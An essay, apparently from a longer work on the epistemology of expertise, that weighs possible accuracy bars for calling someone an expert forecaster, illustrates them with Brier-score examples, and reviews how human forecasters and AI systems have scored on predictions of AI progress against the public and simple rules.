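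Watson's bar falls between these. It doesn't depend on how many laypeople someone outdoes, so his surviving toxicologists are still experts. But the practices of a field's members determine what counts as a high level, so it is hard to see how all of them could fall short. By that standard Gall was presumably an expert, though perhaps on phrenology and not on personality. Goldman allows for this with a weak sense of "expert", which covers someone who knows a field's evidence and arguments thoroughly but is largely wrong on its main questions. A person who had read every forecast of AI and knew the case for each, but whose own forecasts were poor, would be an expert in this sense. So would a miasma theorist, but a patient who believed him about how cholera spreads would have been wrong. A bar set by a field's practices therefore doesn't support Grundmann's idea that an expert is someone to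 defer to.

The alternative is to set the bar according to what the evidence and methods of the time could support. Newton would pass, and Gall would fail, because no evidence available to him supported reading personality from skulls. This bar is absolute, since everyone in a period could fall below it by using their evidence badly. But people who pass it could still be wrong most of the time. If today's evidence supported no more than thirty right answers in a hundred about AI, Ines would be doing as well as anyone could and would pass.

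It is hard to find out how accurate a forecast today's evidence allows. The best sign that a level of accuracy is possible is usually that somebody has reached it. When all the forecasters do badly, their scores alone don't show whether the questions were too hard for anyone or the forecasters were not good enough.

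## Where the bar could be set for a forecaster

People who say that nobody can forecast AI reliably seldom say how good a reliable forecaster would have to be. There are at least five possible bars:

1. She does better than chance.
2. She does better than the base rate, or than some other simple rule.
3. She is right more often than not.
4. She comes close to the best accuracy that the subject allows.
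5. She is accurate enough for a given decision.

They do not run from easy to hard. A forecaster can be right more often than not and still lose to the base rate.

### A hundred questions about AI

Suppose Marta follows AI closely and Tom only reads the headlines. Both give probabilities for the same hundred yes/no questions about next year, such as whether a named company will release a new model by June. Twenty of the events happen. Tom says 60% every time, because the headlines make everything sound likely. Marta says 70% on thirty questions, and twelve of those events happen. She says 40% on the other seventy, and eight of those happen.

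| Forecaster | Squared gaps, summed over the hundred questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 0.25 |
| Someone who always says 20%, the base rate | 20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04 = 16 | 0.16 |
| Tom | 20 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.36 = 32 | 0.32 |
| Marta | 12 × 0.09 + 18 × 0.49 + 8 × 0.36 + 62 × 0.16 = 22.7 | 0.227 |

Marta's sum has four parts because she gave two different probabilities and each could turn out well or badly.

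Marta does much better than Tom. If most people are like Tom, she is an expert under the comparative conception. She also does a little better than someone who gives every event a 50% chance. But she does clearly worse than someone who knows only that about one in five of the events will happen.

### Better than chance

People who want to dismiss a whole field often set the bar at chance. Goldman recalls in *Expertise* that readers took Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting to show that the average expert was no more accurate than a dart-throwing chimp. A forecaster who does no better than chance is no use to people who take her forecasts at face value, but beating chance does much less to show that she is an expert.

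For yes/no questions, the usual stand-in for chance is a person who always says 50%. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted the Brier Index, a scale built around that person, for ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions for people and AI systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, writes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that always saying 50% earns 50% on the index and perfect foresight earns 100%. Subtracting the square root of the Brier score from one gives a scale with those two marks. On that scale, Marta gets 52%, Tom gets 43%, and the person who always states the base rate gets 60%, which is above chance but takes no skill.

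Chance can also mean Marta's own hundred answers, shuffled and assigned to the questions at random. About six of the thirty events marked 70% would then happen, compared with twelve for her actual answers, and the shuffled answers would score about 0.263. Marta's 0.227 is better, so she can tell to some extent which events are likelier than others. Someone who always says 20% easily beats someone who always says 50%, but shuffling doesn't change his score, because he gives every event the same probability and can't tell one from another. If the bar is supposed to detect knowledge of the particular questions, the shuffled answers are the better version of chance.

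### Better than a simple method

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an international working group's guide to checking weather forecasts, distinguishes accuracy, or how closely forecasts match events, from skill, or accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference can be random chance, "no change" from the latest observation, or the long-term average, though the guide adds that chance is usually not the best choice. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training text for forecasters, explains that the reference is usually a forecast that anybody could prepare without effort or knowledge. If a forecaster can't beat that reference, her predictions are no better than those her client could have made without her.

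The usual way to express skill on yes/no questions is the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and someone who only matches the reference has a skill of 0. With the person who always says 50% as the reference, Marta's skill is 1 − 0.227 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.09. With the base rate as the reference, it is 1 − 0.227 ÷ 0.16, or about −0.42.

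Marta could have scored better without knowing in advance that exactly twenty events would happen. Anyone who gives all hundred questions the same probability *p* scores 0.16 + (*p* − 0.2)², so every fixed probability from 0 to 45% scores better than she did. If the questions all ask whether something will change, the rule "no change" means saying 0% each time, which scores 0.20. Her defender could still fairly complain that base rates can be hard to know in advance. Weather forecasters have decades of records to average, but it isn't obvious which past events are "of the same kind" as the release of a new AI model, and different choices give different rates.

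The choice of rule can matter more on other questions. If the question is about next year's record on some benchmark, "no change" would be easy to beat in years of fast progress, while "the trend continues" would be hard to beat. Someone who says that forecasters of AI beat simple rules should say which rules.

The number of questions matters too. JWGFVR recommends putting error bounds on any score, especially when events are rare or when comparing two forecasters. Marta's gap to the base rate is 0.067. On a hundred independent questions, its standard error is about 0.03, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap. On twenty-five questions with the same pattern of answers, the standard error would be about 0.06, too large to rule out bad luck.

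People who follow a subject closely often predict less accurately than a rule that ignores nearly all of it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies in which specialists and statistical formulas made predictions from the same evidence. The formulas almost always did at least as well as the specialists, and later studies have mostly had similar results.

Splitting Marta's score into the three parts that JWGFVR describes shows where she goes wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.16. Resolution measures how well she separates likelier events from less likely ones. Events happened 40% of the time in her first group and about 11% of the time in her second, which takes 0.017 off her score. Reliability measures how closely her probabilities match how often the events happened. Her 70% should have been 40% and her 40% should have been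 about 11%, which adds 0.084. Her score is therefore 0.16 − 0.017 + 0.084 = 0.227. Marta's forecasts contain information that the base rate leaves out, but overstating her probabilities hurts her score more than sorting the questions helps it.

Philosophers call a person reliable if she is usually right. Here the word has its meteorological sense, in which a forecaster is reliable if, for example, the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Someone who always says 20% is reliable in this sense if about 20% of the events happen, even if he can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. The claim that nobody forecasts AI reliably could therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

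The debate about expertise usually contrasts relative standards with absolute ones, but beating the base rate has features of both. It is a comparison, and it has the same form as a comparison with a person. If Tom's 0.32 goes into the skill formula as the reference score, Marta's skill is 0.29. It differs from a comparison with people because it behaves like a threshold in two respects. The base rate would score the same if everyone became worse at forecasting, and forecasters could all pass or all fail.

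Yet the base rate's score isn't a fixed level either, because it changes with the questions. If fifty of the hundred events had happened, the base rate would score 0.25, and if only two had, it would score about 0.02. A threshold set this way falls between relative and absolute, because it compares the forecaster with something that isn't a person. This weakens one argument against thresholds, that any particular level is arbitrary, since 0.16 follows from the questions once someone has chosen the method.

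The gap between the two comparisons can also close. Tom could look up how often such events happen and say 20% from then on. If most people did that, Marta would no longer be better than most people, so she would no longer be an expert on the comparative conception. Whether she is an expert in that sense therefore depends on other people not using a rule that is available to all of them.

### Right more often than not

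A probability of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself, so applying this bar requires converting forecasts into yes-or-no answers. The simplest way is to count anything above 50% as "yes" and anything below as "no". Marta then says yes thirty times and is right twelve times, and says no seventy times and is right sixty-two times. She is right seventy-four times in a hundred, well over half.

Someone who always says no gets eighty.

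A well-known case in meteorology is similar. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes an 1884 report by J. P. Finley on an experimental programme of tornado forecasts in the United States. Finley claimed that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct, counting both "tornado" and "no tornado". Critics soon attacked this method, because tornadoes are so rare that a person who never predicted one would also have been right nearly every time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, scores the same forecasts in other ways and finds them 36% more accurate than random chance. The chance baseline is the number of correct forecasts expected if the forecaster scattered the same number of yeses and noes at random. Marta would get sixty-two answers in a hundred right that way. She gets twelve more, out of a possible thirty-eight, so she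 is about 32% better than chance. Finley's forecasts did contain information, though far less than "95% correct" suggests.

A bar of being right half the time is too easy when most of the answers are no, and much harder when there are many possible answers. Ines, choosing among ten periods, did far better than guessing but was right much less than half the time. Whether she or Marta counts as reliable by this standard depends heavily on the wording of the questions.

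Setting the bar by overall accuracy has a further problem. Marta is right 74% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when she says yes. A layperson who believes her whenever she says that something will happen will usually be wrong, and those may be the very times he consults her. It would be more useful to him to apply the bar separately to her yeses and her noes, in which case only her noes would pass.

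One half does matter as a threshold for yes/no questions when several people agree. Grundmann notes that agreement among people who are not even minimally reliable is a sign that they are wrong. If three forecasters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 35% of the time, and adding more forecasters lowers that further. The effect requires independence, which is hard to expect of people who read the same news about AI.

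### As good as the subject allows

A forecaster may do badly because she is bad at forecasting or because her subject is hard to forecast. Goldman points out in *Expertise* that one-day and two-day weather forecasts are quite accurate, while eight-day forecasts are not. The same meteorologists, with the same training, make both. Similarly, he says economists often fail to predict economic developments because so many independent variables affect them, and he thinks this counts very little against their expertise on other economic questions.

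Suppose a forecaster uses all the available evidence about the hundred AI questions and makes no mistakes with it. The evidence might show only that twenty of the events have a 60% chance and the other eighty have a 10% chance, so those are her forecasts. On average, twelve of the first group and eight of the second will happen, and her Brier score will be (20 × 0.24 + 80 × 0.09) ÷ 100, or 0.12. Nobody with the same evidence could expect to do better. If the bar were a score of 0.10, even the best possible forecaster would on average fall short of it, and it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't know how to forecast.

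But if only two of the hundred events happened, anyone who always stated the base rate would meet the same bar.

Instead of requiring a fixed score, we could ask how close a forecaster comes to 0.12. Marta, at 0.227, isn't close. The person who always states the base rate is closer, at 0.16, but doesn't use the evidence that separates the two groups.

The best score anyone could expect to achieve is probably the fairest bar for judging a forecaster's competence. One drawback is that it is generous in subjects that no one can predict. Someone who says 50% before each of a hundred fair coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 and meets the bar, because no one can expect to do better. Few people would call her an expert on coin tosses. The bar needs to be combined with a comparison to other people, and then nobody qualifies, since everyone can say 50%.

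The other drawback is that the limit is usually unknown. The uncertainty part of the Brier score doesn't measure it. A hundred questions about coin tosses and a hundred about whether the tide will be rising at a given hour might both resolve yes about half the time, giving each set an uncertainty of about 0.25. But a forecaster with a tide table could answer nearly all the tide questions correctly.

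Goldman's weather example suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare the same people's forecasts over short and long ranges. Meteorologists who did well at one day and badly at eight have at least shown that they can forecast, so it is more plausible that the difficulty of the eight-day questions explains their errors. A forecaster of AI who was accurate about next month and poor about next decade would have a similar defence. It wouldn't be conclusive, since long-range forecasting may need skills that short-range forecasting doesn't, and it isn't available to someone who does badly at every range.

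### Accurate enough for a decision

JWGFVR separates the quality of a forecast, or how well it matches events, from its value, or how much it helps someone decide. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. A forecast that puts a thunderstorm in the wrong place scores badly on most measures but may still have value, because it can alert a forecaster to expect storms in the region.

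Suppose that each of the hundred events would hurt a certain company if it were unprepared, and that preparing for one costs 10. If an unprepared company loses 40, the results are:

- If it never prepares, it loses 20 × 40, which is 800.
- If it prepares for everything, it spends 1,000.
- If it prepares for the thirty events that Marta thinks more likely than not, it spends 300 and loses 8 × 40 on the ones she missed, which makes 620.

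Going by the base rate, the company would never have prepared, because a 20% chance of losing 40 costs less on average than preparing. Marta therefore saves it 180, even though her Brier score is worse. If the loss were 20 instead of 40, never preparing would cost 400 and following Marta would cost 300 + 160 = 460. The same record is good enough for a company that stands to lose 40 but not for one that stands to lose 20.

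The first company also has to use her forecasts correctly. If it prepared whenever she gave a chance above 25%, the level at which preparing is worthwhile here, it would take her 40% literally and prepare for everything.

For some decisions, a forecaster even has reason to exaggerate. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of missing an event are so serious that forecasting fog too often may be justified, though it makes the forecaster's Brier score much worse. It seems cleaner for the forecaster to state her honest probability and let the airport decide how much risk to take, because an exaggerated forecast is of no use to anyone who faces different consequences.

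Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench, which uses only yes/no questions. It says its clients mostly want probabilities for several outcomes, with reasons, often on subjects with little data. The company has an obvious interest in concluding that a benchmark score is no substitute for its services, but the distinction between answering yes/no questions and doing what its clients want doesn't depend on that interest.

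This bar is an awkward test of whether Marta is an expert, though, because she would be an expert for one company and not for another, even if neither she nor the questions had changed. It makes more sense as a test of whether a company should act on what she says.

### Which bar the philosophers have in mind

None of the philosophers discussed so far was writing about Brier scores, so placing them takes some interpretation.

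Grundmann probably sets the bar somewhere above a reliability of 0.5. He calls someone below the bar "unreliable in an absolute sense" and gives a reliability below 0.5 as an example, but he probably means this as a clear case of being too unreliable. He also describes experts as "objectively excellent judgers", and being right 51 times in 100 is well short of excellent. He argues that laypeople should defer to experts on any judgment in the domain, and on that argument Marta's yeses would be a problem whatever her total.

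Goldman is harder to place because his explicit threshold, a number of true beliefs, isn't one of the five. But when he explains why it makes sense to consult experts, he says that expertise should carry "a reasonably high probability of obtaining truths", which is presumably above one half. He seems to ask less of forecasters, apparently because their subject is hard. He accepts that there are legitimate superforecasters, though he describes their superiority as relatively modest, and he calls forecasting an unusually challenging domain.

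Watson sets the bar at a high level of performance by the standards of a field's practitioners in their own era. This comes nearest to requiring the best performance the evidence allows, but it relies on what practitioners regard as good work, so a field whose members all forecast less accurately than the base rate could still have experts. Croce wants a minimum standard for epistemic authorities in order to keep out reckless people, and beating chance, or something slightly stricter, might do that.

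Neither Coady nor Levy sets a bar. But Coady's experts are supposed to give laypeople accurate answers, and while Tom would get better answers from Marta than from himself, he would do better still using the base rate, if he knew how to find it. Coady could reply that Tom doesn't know how, and that anyone who told him would be more useful to consult than Marta. That seems right, and it means that how useful an expert is to laypeople depends partly on which methods those laypeople already have.

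Marta is a difficult case for both sides. She counts as an expert under Coady's definition if most people are like Tom, and her seventy-four right answers also clear a bar of one half. She falls short only if the bar is set at a meteorologist's level.

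## How forecasters of AI have scored against people and against simple rules

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts about politics and economics from 284 specialists. His 2005 book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment*, is responsible for much of expert forecasting's poor reputation. As a group, the specialists barely beat chance and did worse than crude rules that extrapolated from the past. Knowing a subject well gave them little advantage over informed outsiders.

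Forecasters of AI have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for forecasters to predict how AI systems would score on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected a best score of about 13% within a year, but it reached about 50%. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress, and he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher had too. If so, the forecasters were more accurate than the typical researcher, although their prediction was far too low.

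Later studies cover more forecasters and more questions, but many of the questions are not about AI.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the others were domain experts, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The scores came out in September 2025, in a full report and a summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

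*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the Institute's definition of a superforecaster. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year, but they had shown this on geopolitical questions.

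Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields scored almost the same. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. So the typical participant would count as an expert under the comparative conception, at least compared with the educated public, but not under a threshold conception that requires the accuracy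 of a simple rule.

That result is for all 38 questions in the tournament, which covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The summary gives no separate comparison with the public or the simple rules for the AI questions. On those questions, the comparison with the rules may well come out differently. The Institute says that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, but AI benchmark scores moved fast. A rule predicting no change would have missed all the AI results described below, so a participant who gave any real chance to improvement probably beat it on those questions. It is harder to guess how the trend rule did.

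The near-tie between superforecasters and experts may also combine two opposite results. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

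Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, works with the Institute. Any bias this gave the Institute would probably favour superforecasters, so there is little reason to suspect the scoring on this point.

### Four AI outcomes

The Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

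| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Whether 9.7% is a bad result depends on how the questions were set up and what the figure measures. If a question divided the possible scores into ten ranges, someone guessing blindly would give each of them 10%. If there were only three ranges, 9.7% on the right one would be much worse than guessing. If the figure is instead the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, even a well-calibrated forecaster will be that surprised about one time in ten. The Institute's summary does not describe the ranges, so these averages don't show whether either group did worse than chance.

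The comparison between the groups is safer, because both answered the same questions. For each of the four outcomes, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in AI generally would raise all four at once. We therefore can't multiply the ratios, which would make the results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. The four questions may provide little more evidence than one, and then the experts' advantage is closer to the two-to-four range.

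The Olympiad question also has a selection problem. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could be scored by mid-2025 only because AI had won. Otherwise the question would still be open, and the superforecasters' scepticism would not yet count in their favour. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to many separate events should expect about one in forty-three of them to occur, and a list of events that occurred early will contain only the forecaster's misses.

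There is some doubt about who the "domain experts" were. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which discusses other AI questions from the same tournament, pools AI specialists with general existential-risk specialists and experts from unrelated fields, because so few AI specialists answered. About two-thirds of the pooled experts were specialists in AI or general existential risk. It is still plausible that the experts' lead on AI reflected knowledge, since the AI specialists had generally predicted somewhat earlier dates for capabilities than the other participants, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

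The correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. The results therefore don't help the many listeners who will want to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of such risks get slow feedback and that good short-run proxies are hard to find.

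The more accurate participants did not lean towards either optimism or pessimism about long-run risk. This finding is weak, because with 38 questions each person's score depends a good deal on luck, which would hide any modest correlation between accuracy and views on risk. The result also doesn't show that accurate and inaccurate people judge long-run risk equally well, since nobody can score those judgments yet.

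### Questions about AI alone

A survey on AI progress in 2025 avoids the problem of mixed subjects. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the respondents' median forecasts for several benchmarks with the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI found the median "basically right" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench. The median was fairly close on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench.

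For two of these benchmarks we can work out what a no-change rule would have scored:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Error of the median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |

The respondents beat the rule by a wide margin on both, in a subject where they were expected to do very badly.

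A trend rule is harder to construct. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Adding another 22 points would give 46%, which is close to the outcome, but multiplying by twelve again would give 288%, which is impossible. For a fair test of whether a trend rule would have beaten these forecasters, the kind of trend has to be chosen before looking at the outcome.

The survey's respondents erred in both directions. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best actual score was 81% (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Their record may not carry over to a survey of researchers or to forecasts for 2040, because they were forecasting a year or less ahead and people who volunteer to predict benchmark scores probably follow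 benchmarks more closely than most AI researchers do.

An earlier analysis by the forecasting platform Metaculus of all its AI questions found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines and did better on numerical questions than on yes/no questions. On yes/no questions, they had a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus was scoring itself, and it was answering a critic who had called its performance on these questions "near chance". It argued that 0.207 is clearly better than the 0.25 a coin flip would score.

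A score of 0.207 is fair, but it does not show that the forecasters beat the base rate. Someone who always forecast the base rate would also score 0.207 if about 29% of the questions resolved yes, and would score better than the forecasters if fewer than 29% or more than 71% did.

### Todd's ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute began its standing survey panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel that August, compared its forecasts and others with eighteen months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were the most pessimistic. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who had read their "six months"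 as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

In both Todd's scoring and the tournament, experts did better on AI than superforecasters. Unlike the tournament, Todd scored only AI forecasts, and he added company leaders, who were not a group in the tournament.

Some forecasts were far too low. Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

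Other misses were smaller. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete four times in five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

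The FrontierMath forecasts contrast with Epoch AI's survey. Both groups were forecasters of AI, but one was almost exactly right about the end of 2025, while most of the other expected the score at the end of 2026 to be lower than what AI systems had already reached.

Todd's method tends to find underestimates, though, because he was writing in October 2026 about forecasts for the end of that year. A forecast that is too low is refuted as soon as a result exceeds it, but one that is too high can't be refuted until the deadline passes. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may well be too high, and it was still open when he wrote. This timing can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but the final tally could be less one-sided than the October one.

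Todd also has an interest in the result. He argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he grades himself alongside the others and concludes that he did better than most. To his credit, he reports his misses. The worst was giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem, which mathematicians had not yet formally validated. If the solution holds, the squared error of Todd's forecast is 0.93², or about 0.86. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimated date for such a result was about 2054.

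Todd explained that he often set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress would last. It did, so his forecasts were less accurate than a rule that extended the faster trend would have been, but more accurate than one that extended the slower trend. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they grew by adding points, but at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is better thought of as a doubling, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

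His ranking of company leaders needs particular care. A date that slips from six months to eighteen is wrong by a factor of three, which is more than "a little". Leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and essays, where somebody has to decide what counts as a forecast. They have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. They also see their companies' unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so part of their accuracy may come from information and influence that other forecasters lack.

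LEAP's own questions are not all easy to score either. One asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The report on the panel first presented the answer as the probability of that scenario. The Institute changed the wording after readers of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That forecast can be scored in 2030 only by asking the panel again, and the result will reflect panellists' opinions as much as AI progress.

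### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, which a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland graded its numerical predictions for 2025 using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long.

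In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so something the scenario placed ten months after publication would take about fifteen. By July a preliminary update had raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd, citing another of the group's updates, gives 70% to 90% and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

These percentages depend on choices of method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors thought the lower figures more informative and led with them, though the higher ones were more flattering. On METR's 80% horizon, the pace was 1.04 measured against the central path of their model, and 0.66 measured against the graph they had published, which contained an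 error but was what a reader in 2025 would have seen.

Some of the scenario's predictions were less accurate than assuming no change. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%. Assuming no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

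Grading *AI 2027* as if it were a median forecast is also slightly unfair. Todd describes it as a modal forecast, meaning the single course of events that its authors thought most likely. If delays are more common than unexpected speedups, the most likely story will usually run ahead of the median one, even when its authors have made no mistake.

Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked it claim by claim and found that the technical forecasts had held up but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. He also got the size of the largest training run of 2024 about right. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines and AI that shifted people's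 political views, and these did not happen, or not on the scale he feared. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

A rule that always predicted no change would have done better than the forecasters on most of the political claims and worse on the technical ones. Most of the failed forecasts predicted a change, and politics changed less than expected.

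Nardo's evidence is one person's reading of the claims, with no probabilities to score and no list of questions fixed in advance. Nardo also belongs to the same community of forecasters and writes of "our track record". The division between technical and political claims is less clear than it sounds, since the SWE-bench forecast was as technical as anything in the scenario and went badly. Still, Kokotajlo accepts some of the political failures, and the same pattern appears in both of his scenarios. Nardo adds that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 scenario, although it looked only two years ahead instead of five and took months to write. This lack of precision will make its errors harder to identify.

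### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers have tested AI systems as forecasters far more often than they have tested people, though almost always on general questions. The main test is ForecastBench, introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues. In their first results, expert human forecasters did better than the best model. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters still led on every kind of question in March 2026.

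By July, superforecasters no longer had a clear lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecaster median on "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Many systems already do better than superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which a computer generates from statistics such as share prices. AI has a natural advantage on these because the work consists of looking up data and finding base rates.

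The finding of parity is weaker than it might seem. The Institute's test did not rule out equal accuracy, but that does not show that the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For Cassi AI the p-value was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, and the Institute compares the systems with them by a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that the questions answered so far were mostly short-range. It has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute's caveats also weaken the case for parity.

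*The copier line* compares the entries with the current market price, which forecasters could see on market questions. A system could do reasonably well by copying it. Of 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than the price. Only about thirteen would do so by chance if every entry were exactly as good as the price, so most of these systems were producing less accurate forecasts than the price they could have copied. An entry can match the superforecasters and still do worse than the price.

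Results on Metaculus are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which brings together several of the platform's tests, finds that the bots forecast better than the public, about as well as the community's combined forecast, and worse than professional forecasters.

None of this shows how well AI systems forecast AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, notes that ForecastBench includes questions about professional chess players' ratings and that the Metaculus series includes questions about podcast rankings.

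Superforecasters predicted the fastest progress of any group on one AI question, which was when AI would beat their own forecasting score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the LEAP panel's median forecasts were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. If the July results hold up, all three dates will probably prove too late, and the superforecasters will have been the closest. This may be because they know more about forecasting than about mathematics benchmarks.

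### Do they all perform poorly?

Participants in the tournament forecast far better than the educated public across its subjects, and in Todd's comparison AI experts forecast AI better than the public did. Among forecasters, the experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes.

The evidence on whether forecasters beat simple rules is mixed. The claim that individuals can't beat them comes from questions on many subjects, and on fast-moving benchmarks forecasters easily beat a rule that predicts no change. None of these studies fairly compares forecasters with a trend rule on AI questions alone, with the trend chosen in advance. I expect this would be a harder test, because Todd's case suggests that forecasters tend to hedge against a trend that then continues.

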